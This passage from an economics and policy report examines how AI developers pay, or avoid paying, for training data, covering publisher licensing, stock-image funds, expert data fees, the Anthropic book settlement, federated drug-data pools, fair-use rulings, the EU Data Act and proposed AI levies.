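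Such contracts may be common. PYMNTS's *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training* (2026) reports that Google has asked publishers who join a programme of AI article summaries to grant it broad rights, which could include training. Publishers who refuse will eventually lose the annual fee they receive for appearing in Google News. A contract like this appears to be about displaying articles, and the publisher may be unable to tell how much of the fee pays for training.

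Developers' demand for training data doesn't seem to have fallen either, and Kelly himself rejects the idea that training is finished. In June 2026, 52 per cent of the crawler requests that Cloudflare could classify were for AI training, up from 22 per cent in spring 2025, according to Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on*. Requests are a rough measure of demand, since crawlers visit many pages repeatedly. But together with Google's refusal to pay for training on open pages, the figures suggest that developers still want the text and see less need to pay publishers for it.

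Publishers can also charge more easily for material used in answers than for material used in training. A developer can train on an old copy of an archive for years, but to give tonight's football results it needs new reports, which a newspaper can refuse to supply. Publishers can also show a clearer loss from answers. Conroy cites a 2025 Pew Research Center study in which people who saw an AI summary in Google clicked on an ordinary search result 8 per cent of the time, about half as often as people who saw no summary. Those who saw a summary clicked on a link inside it 1 per cent of the time.

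### What payment for answers rewards

Suppose a Basque magazine closed ten years ago and left a large archive online. Good Basque text is scarce, so the archive might noticeably improve a model's Basque. But few people ask questions that need its old articles, so the magazine's owner would earn almost nothing if paid per use. Under the same scheme, a news site that reports tonight's election results could earn a good deal, although its article would hardly change the loss of a model trained on trillions of tokens.

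Paying for answers rewards valuable work. A model cannot learn during training who won an election held afterward, so someone has to send reporters to the count. But if developers paid only for answers, they would give little reward for data that teaches a general skill, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems or conversations in a rare language. Hospital A would also earn little for its recordings, because they would improve the ECG model through training and the finished model would never look them up.

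It is hard to tell which of the pages a chatbot reads affect its answers. Pachal cites a study of more than 548,000 pages, which found that only about 15 per cent of what ChatGPT retrieved reached its final answers. Another study, of 1.4 million prompts, found that ChatGPT relied heavily on the discussion site Reddit for background on a subject but rarely cited it. A scheme that pays for citations would leave most of Reddit's contribution unpaid. Google's rule about influence could in principle cover that contribution, but outsiders cannot tell whether it does.

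Publishers will probably adapt their content to whatever earns money. Some see Google's pilot as a chance to learn which content is useful to its AI and to change their own to match. If many websites respond by covering the same popular questions, their content will add little for a model to learn.

### Funds for photographers

Stock-image companies that license their collections to developers have to decide how to share the proceeds among the thousands of photographers who uploaded the pictures. Shutterstock set up a contributor fund in 2022, when it announced that it would sell OpenAI's image generator to its customers. The fund pays photographers according to how much of their work is in the datasets Shutterstock licenses. Adobe trained its Firefly image generator on its own stock library. In 2023 it paid photographers a bonus based on how many pictures they had supplied and how often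 customers had licensed them in the previous year.

Shutterstock's rule rewards volume, so a photographer with 500 nearly identical sunsets would earn more than one with 50 pictures of rare insects, unless Shutterstock had rejected the duplicates. Adobe's rule also takes demand into account, but customers choosing pictures for brochures may not pick the ones most useful for training an image generator. A blurred photograph of an unusual object might be more useful than another popular picture of people in a meeting.

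The sums per picture are small. Freepik, a rival company, told Reuters in 2024 that it had licensed most of its archive to two technology companies at two to four cents per image. At that rate, a photographer's 1,000 pictures would bring in $20 to $40 before Freepik took its share. The Unsplash photographers who cut their uploads after an unpaid release might have welcomed even a small payment, but $40 is unlikely to persuade a professional to contribute if they expect to lose clients to an image generator.

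### Fees for new data from experts

Developers pay individuals much more to create new data. Mercor, an American company, recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to write and grade training examples. In October 2025 it said it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of over $85 an hour. That month, OpenAI was reportedly offering former investment bankers $150 an hour to build financial models for training its AI.

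Mercor's figure comes to almost $550 million a year, about eleven times what OpenAI pays News Corp. Much of the money spent on training data has therefore gone to people who produce new data, and a count of publishers' deals doesn't include them.

The hourly rate reflects what the expert could earn elsewhere. It doesn't depend on how much the examples improve the model, so the developer bears the risk that they turn out to be useless. In return, the developer can specify what it wants, check the work and stop hiring people whose work is poor. This is an ordinary employment relationship and avoids most of the problems of data valuation, but it gives experts little reason to suggest a better kind of example than the kind they were asked for.

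Payment can depend on what current models can already do. In 2024 the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI offered $500,000 in prizes for difficult questions, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 and $500 for each of the next 500. They accepted only questions that leading models had failed to answer. The questions were for a test called Humanity's Last Exam, not for training, but a buyer of training data could use the same filter to avoid paying for what its model has already learned.

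### The Anthropic settlement

Some contributors are paid only after they sue. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement covered about 480,000 books at roughly $3,000 each before legal fees, and the author and publisher usually split the payment for each book.

Earlier that year, the judge had ruled that training on the books was fair use, and so lawful without the authors' permission. He also ruled that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies. The money therefore compensates authors for piracy and gives Anthropic no licence for future training. An author could claim a share of $3,000 for a novel that Anthropic had downloaded from a pirate site, but would receive nothing for an equally useful one that it had bought second-hand and scanned.

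To qualify, a book also needed a timely US copyright registration. None of these conditions relate to model accuracy. A payment of $3,000 for a novel of about 125,000 tokens works out to 2.4 cents per token. At that price, DeepSeek's collection of 32 trillion tokens would cost nearly $770 billion, more than any developer would pay for training data.

A voluntary deal gives a better idea of what a book can earn, though prices vary widely. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered some of its authors a three-year training licence for selected non-fiction titles at $5,000 per book, half of it for the author. Authors could refuse. A developer might not pay the same for every book in a library.

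### Pools without payment

Some organisations have trained models together without paying one another. The MELLODDY project, which ran from 2019 to 2022, included ten competing drug companies, among them AstraZeneca, Bayer and Novartis, and seven technology and academic partners. European public funding covered part of its budget of about €18 million.

The companies wanted to predict how molecules behave in laboratory tests. They used federated learning to train the part of the model that turns a molecule's structure into features. Each company privately trained the last part, which makes predictions for its own tests, so its rivals could not see what it was trying to develop. Every company could use the improved shared part, regardless of how much data it had supplied.

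The combined data covered more than 21 million molecules and 2.6 billion measurements. The project's final paper, published in 2023, reported that all ten companies got better models overall than they had trained alone. The project estimated a modest gain of around 4 per cent for classifying molecules as active or inactive, and larger gains for tests of safety and of how the body absorbs and processes a drug. Adding more data continued to improve the models, but each addition helped less.

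MELLODDY shows that competitors will release data without payment if they can hide its most sensitive part and someone subsidises the work. It provides much less evidence about free-riding, since the companies had already run the experiments for their own purposes. After it ended, some drug companies continued joint training in other groups. In 2025 several of them, including Johnson & Johnson, whose Janssen division had taken part in MELLODDY, joined a network that trains a protein-structure model on their private data.

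In a study published in 2021, twenty institutions around the world jointly trained a model called EXAM to predict how much oxygen COVID-19 patients would need. On a standard measure of accuracy, the joint model was on average 16 per cent better than models trained at a single site, and 38 per cent better when tested on other hospitals' patients. The hospitals already had the records and faced the same emergency, so they had unusually strong reasons to cooperate.

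The American drug company Eli Lilly offers something closer to a reward in kind. Since 2025 it has let selected small biotechnology companies use models trained on its own research data, and in return asks them for data to train the models further. The small companies get predictions they could not have afforded, and Lilly gets data on molecules unlike its own.

### Payment by measured contribution

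None of these arrangements is known to pay data owners by Shapley value or by any similar score of how much their data improved a model. Google keeps its formula secret, so it could be using such a score, but its rules refer only to answers. There seems to be no deployed system of this kind anywhere, though a private contract could include one. Contributors can usually raise their income without making the model any better:

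| Payment | What mainly sets the amount | How a contributor can earn more |
|---|---|---|
| Lump-sum licence | Bargaining power and legal risk | Block crawlers or threaten to sue |
| Per crawl | Pages fetched | Attract more crawlers |
| Per use in answers | Pages used, as the buyer or collective counts them | Cover what people are asking about |
| Stock-image fund | Pictures supplied, sometimes sales | Upload more pictures |
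| Expert fee | Hours worked | Work longer |
| Settlement | Number of eligible works | Register copyright promptly |

A few systems pay for measured improvement, but not for training data. Gauntlet, which runs on a blockchain called Bittensor, lets strangers help train a language model on their own computers. It pays them in a digital currency according to how much their updates lower the model's loss, much as Harris and Waggoner proposed for data. In 2025, Gauntlet's developers used it to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters on text from a public collection, so the participants were paid for their computing. The American hedge fund Numerai pays outsiders for stock-market predictions, partly according to how much each prediction adds to everyone else's.

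ProRata, an American start-up, estimates how much each source contributed to an AI answer and promises publishers half of the revenue. As far as Kelly knows, it has not paid them yet.

Google has also run something close to a leave-one-out test. During negotiations over European copyright rules, it removed European news from the search results of 1 per cent of users in eight countries. Liu (2025), in *Our experiment on the value of European news content*, reports that people used Google 0.8 per cent less and that its advertising revenue from searches did not change. The test measured a search engine's income rather than a model's accuracy, and Google had an interest in a low figure. A short test on a few users also can't show whether people would lose trust in a search engine that never had any news. Publishers who want to be paid by contribution might find that the buyer measures their contribution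 as zero.

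## Alternatives to rewarding contribution: free use, compulsory sharing and levies

The case for having developers pay by measured contribution depends on three premises: people supply more or better data when the reward rises, someone can measure contributions at a tolerable cost, and the gain in accuracy is worth more than the payments and the cost of administering them.

A developer and a government would judge that last premise differently. If a developer pays $10 million for an archive it could have used for free, the publisher gains what the developer loses, and society loses only the time lawyers and accountants spend on the deal. Society gains from the payment only if it leads someone to produce or release data that would otherwise be unavailable.

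Supporters of free use doubt that payments bring in enough extra data to justify the trouble. Compulsory sharing relies on a legal duty instead of a reward. A levy still funds payments to contributors, but nobody measures what each one added.

### The case for free use

Data is non-rival, so existing data does the most good when everyone can train on it. Any price will lead some developers to leave out useful text.

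Bargaining is expensive too. Anthropic said in a court filing that it had trained its Claude models on song lyrics along with billions of other copyrighted works, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). Suppose again that a developer pays $1 billion for 32 trillion tokens, so that someone who wrote 100,000 words is owed about $4. If a clerk on $30 an hour needs ten minutes to find that person and agree terms, the clerk's time costs $5, which is more than the writer is owed. The legal scholar Matthew Sag argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) that licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible.

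At the same price, however, a large owner such as a newspaper with a million articles of 800 words would receive about $31,000. That is enough to pay for a short negotiation, and publishers have often received far more. The cost of bargaining is therefore a good reason to excuse developers from signing a contract with every blogger, but not from paying news publishers.

Some defenders of free use object to payment on principle. Matthew Sinclair, who represents the technology trade association CCIA in Britain, told a parliamentary committee that copyright was never meant to regulate learning, though he accepted that distinctive datasets could justify licensing deals. OpenAI told the British government that letting copyright owners opt out would also hold back tools that don't compete with human authors, such as translation and spam detection.

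### Exceptions for text and data mining

Many countries allow some training on copyrighted works without permission, through exceptions for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large collections). The exceptions differ mainly in whether commercial developers can use them and whether copyright owners can opt out.

| Law | Who may copy works for analysis | Can owners refuse? |
|---|---|---|
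| EU copyright directive, Article 3 | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, for scientific research | No |
| EU copyright directive, Article 4 | Anyone with lawful access | Yes, with a machine-readable notice for online works |
| United Kingdom | Anyone with lawful access, for non-commercial research | No |
| Japan | Anyone, unless the purpose is to enjoy the work or the use unreasonably harms its owner | No general right to |
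| Singapore | Anyone with lawful access | No, not even by contract |

Few people defend the European opt-out. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) criticises it because there is no agreed standard for the notices, developers ignore existing ones such as robots.txt, and it is hard to find out who owns a work. It proposes an EU register of opt-outs. Courts are still working out what Article 4 covers. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled that it did not cover song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised.

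The European Commission opened a consultation on copyright on 29 September 2026 (The Brussels Times, *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation*, 2026). In November, Germany and ten other member states called for new rules (Euronews, *‘Time for action’*, 2026).

Britain considered copying the European system. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* records that most respondents to its consultation rejected a broad exception with an opt-out. Many in the creative industries thought opting out would be impractical, while some AI developers and researchers thought the plan was stricter than other countries' laws. The law firm Proskauer notes that the government has since moved away from its more developer-friendly proposals, without explaining how developers can lawfully collect training data on a large scale.

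### Fair use in the United States

American developers rely on fair use, a general defence to copyright claims. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled that training language models on books was fair use. Judge William Alsup ruled in the case that led to Anthropic's settlement, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reported. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing the company had offered too little evidence that its models harmed the market for their books. He suggested that authors with better evidence might often win, for instance by showing that machine-written books were crowding out their own. Sag thinks copyright is badly suited to such a diffuse harm because it protects individual works.

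The first appeals court to consider the question ruled against a developer. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training examples, drawing many of the questions from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for the research service Westlaw. In September 2026 Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, held for the court that this copying was not fair use, because ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used its material for much the same purpose. ROSS could have written its own questions from some ten million free court opinions. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), the court replied that ease, unlike necessity, does not justify copying. The search engine generated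 no text of its own, so the ruling offers little guidance on chatbots.

Judge Sidney Stein in New York may soon decide whether it was fair use for OpenAI to train its chatbots on books and news articles, in a group of cases that includes claims by the *New York Times* and the Authors Guild. On 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). Libraries and digital rights groups mostly supported OpenAI, while publishers, actors' and writers' unions and the economist Joseph Stiglitz supported the plaintiffs. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI quotes the US government's brief in its favour and that the publishers' claims cover 10.8 million works. If OpenAI wins, publishers will find it harder to charge for training on anything a developer can already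 read.

### Free use and future supply

Free use may lead people to produce or release less later, as on Unsplash, where affected photographers cut their uploads by nearly 40 per cent.

As a rough calculation, suppose a developer has 1.4 trillion tokens and expects writers to publish as much again. Under the scaling law of Besiroglu and colleagues, if writers withhold 40 per cent of the new text, the developer loses about 30 per cent of the expected improvement. It would lose just as much if a licensing requirement put 40 per cent of the old text out of reach, which could easily happen when most owners are too small to be worth negotiating with. Over time, withheld new text matters more relative to inaccessible old text, because old text goes out of date and makes up less of the total.

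Not all writers would react like the photographers. People who post on forums or publish scientific papers seldom do it for money from readers, so free training usually takes no income from them. It is most likely to discourage work that people produce to sell and that a model can replace. Westlaw, for example, would have little reason to write more headnotes if it lost its subscribers to a model trained on them. American courts consider a similar question when they assess market harm, but they ask it about the works in the case rather than future ones.

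### Compulsory sharing

A government can also require owners to share their data. Compulsory sharing suits data that firms hoard to protect their market position, as in Jones and Tonetti's model, and nobody has to calculate what each record is worth.

The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers data from connected products such as cars, tractors and lifts. A product's user can ask the manufacturer for the data the product generates, or have it sent to another company, such as an insurer or an independent garage. The manufacturer must supply raw and lightly processed data but need not share the conclusions it has drawn from them. It can charge the recipient a reasonable fee that reflects its investment in collecting the data, plus a margin, although small firms and non-profit researchers pay only the cost of supply. Recipients may not use the data to develop a competing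 product, and the largest online platforms cannot receive data this way.

The Act is therefore much narrower than the law Karimireddy and colleagues imagined, under which makers of self-driving cars would share all their recordings. A carmaker can't use the Act to get a rival's data for its own cars. A company that wanted to train a model to spot damaged roads could use it, but would first have to persuade a great many drivers to make the request.

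The objection is that firms will collect less if others can use what they collect, as the ten carmakers did under free sharing. A fee can prevent this. If a law made the ten carmakers share every recording and split its cost equally, each would pay $1 per recording instead of $10. Each would then want a pool of about 46,400 recordings, which is also the best size for the group. A regulator would still have to find out what recordings cost, and the carmakers would have an incentive to exaggerate.

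There is little evidence yet on whether the Data Act has reduced data collection. A manufacturer could avoid the Act by fitting fewer sensors, or by having the car analyse its data and then delete it, since the Act covers only data that the manufacturer can readily obtain. The nearest evidence comes from other industries. Hodgson's simulations of North Sea oil favoured immediate disclosure. Babina, Bahaj and colleagues (2024), in *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry*, found that investment in financial start-ups rose after governments made banks share customers' data at the customers' request. But a company that pays drivers to make recordings for training can stop at any time, whereas banks need to record transactions to run accounts.

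The same distinction matters for hospitals. From March 2029, another EU law, the European Health Data Space, will require hospitals to make most electronic health records available for approved purposes, including training medical algorithms. Users will work on the records in a secure system that hides patients' names, and patients can opt out. The fees users pay are meant to cover preparing the records, not making the original scans. If the three hospitals were in the EU, A's director could no longer simply refuse to share. Doctors would still scan sick children who need it, but C's head of cardiology would have even less reason to buy a hundred extra scans for the model.

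### Levies

A levy collects money from AI companies as a group and pays it to creators as a group. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, called for one in the *Financial Times* in March 2026, arguing that the European opt-out had failed both sides (The Living Library reproduces the passage). Tech.eu's *AI model giants should pay a levy to operate in Europe* (2026) quotes the main terms, and European Business Magazine's *Mistral Wants to Pay Europe for Its Content* gives the rate he suggested. In November the think tank Open Future published a more detailed plan, *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), after consulting Mistral and other developers.

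| | Mistral | Open Future |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | All commercial providers of AI models in Europe, wherever they are based | Companies that sell access in the EU to models trained on publicly available content |
| Base | Revenue, at 1 to 1.5 per cent | A percentage of EU revenue from model access |
| Who receives the money | A European fund for new content and the cultural sector | Mostly creators and rightholders, with a fixed share for libraries, museums, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters |
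| What developers gain | Protection from liability for training on material accessible online | Freedom to train on publicly available content despite opt-outs |
| What stays outside | Voluntary licensing deals | Paywalled content, use in answers, research, and open-source models until someone sells access to them |

Under Open Future's plan, creators could not sign away their right to payment, and collecting societies would have to manage it for them. This would protect a novelist whose publisher would otherwise demand the money as a condition of the contract. Open Future has not decided how large each share should be or where to draw the line for open models.

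The best argument for a levy is that it separates payment from use. A developer owes the same amount whether or not it trains on one more novel, so the levy gives it no reason to leave out useful data. A levy also helps small creators, who rarely get licensing deals, and small developers, who cannot afford them.

The same separation means that creators learn little about which data developers need. Suppose AI companies earn €20 billion a year in the EU and pay a 1 per cent levy on it. If ten million creators shared the €200 million equally, each would get €20, whatever they wrote. Collecting societies could instead divide the money by sales or broadcasts, as they often do with the levies many European countries charge on devices used for private copying. That would favour popular songs over articles in Basque, even though another popular song would improve a model little. Mistral's fund could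 commission scarce material directly, but officials would have to judge what models lack.

Owners also lose the right to refuse. European Business Magazine compares Mistral's proposal to a "compulsory purchase order". Open Future's plan would let owners keep their work out of training by putting it behind a paywall or other access control, so a photographer who objected to training would also have to hide her pictures from the public. If many owners did this, the plan would reduce the public content it is meant to support.

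Creative Commons favours a levy that supports open information in general and gives nobody an individual right to payment. In December 2025, a working paper from the Indian government proposed a compulsory payment linked to revenue and tied to copyright. Bot Populi's *Who pays for the commons* criticises the tie to copyright because it leaves out contributors such as Wikipedia. The academic association BILETA wants Britain to combine a levy with a broad copyright exception, partly because it expects models to be more accurate if owners cannot withdraw their work.

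### Payment and voluntary contribution

Much useful training data comes from people who expect nothing in return, such as Wikipedia's editors and patients who let researchers use their records. Paying them could lead them to contribute less if they come to see their contribution as badly paid work instead of a favour.

The most relevant evidence comes from an online community where members review products. *Motivation of User-Generated Content* (Sun, Dong and McIntyre, 2017) found that total contributions fell after the site began to pay small sums for reviews. Members with few friends on the site wrote about fifteen times as many reviews as before, but those with many friends wrote 90 per cent fewer. Perhaps the well-connected members didn't want their friends to think they were writing for money. But the study compares the site before and after the change, so something else may have contributed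 to the fall.

The randomised experiments here were done offline. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini sent pairs of Israeli school students to collect for charity door to door. Unpaid pairs collected 239 shekels on average. Pairs promised 1 per cent of what they raised, paid from separate funds, collected 154, and those promised 10 per cent collected 219. In *Crowding Out in Blood Donation* (2008), Mellström and Johannesson invited about 260 Swedish students to take the health check needed to become blood donors. Among women, 52 per cent agreed without payment, 30 per cent when offered about $7, and 53 per cent when they could give the $7 to charity. Payment made no significant difference among men.

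*Economic Rewards to Motivate Blood Donations* (Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, 2013), however, reviewed larger field studies of 19 kinds of reward, such as gift cards and paid time off, and found that 18 of them increased donations. Displacement is therefore a risk mainly where payments are small and people already contribute for other reasons. This is true of much of the public web, where a levy or a data dividend might bring each person only a few euros. There is little risk with a doctor whom a developer pays by the hour, or a newspaper that already sells its articles.

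Contributors can also receive recognition instead of money. In *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, Gallus (2017) gave symbolic awards to randomly chosen newcomers on the German-language Wikipedia, which raised the share still editing the following month by about 20 per cent. If money is available, paying the project may be safer than paying individual editors, just as the Swedish women stayed willing to give blood when they could donate their payment to charity.
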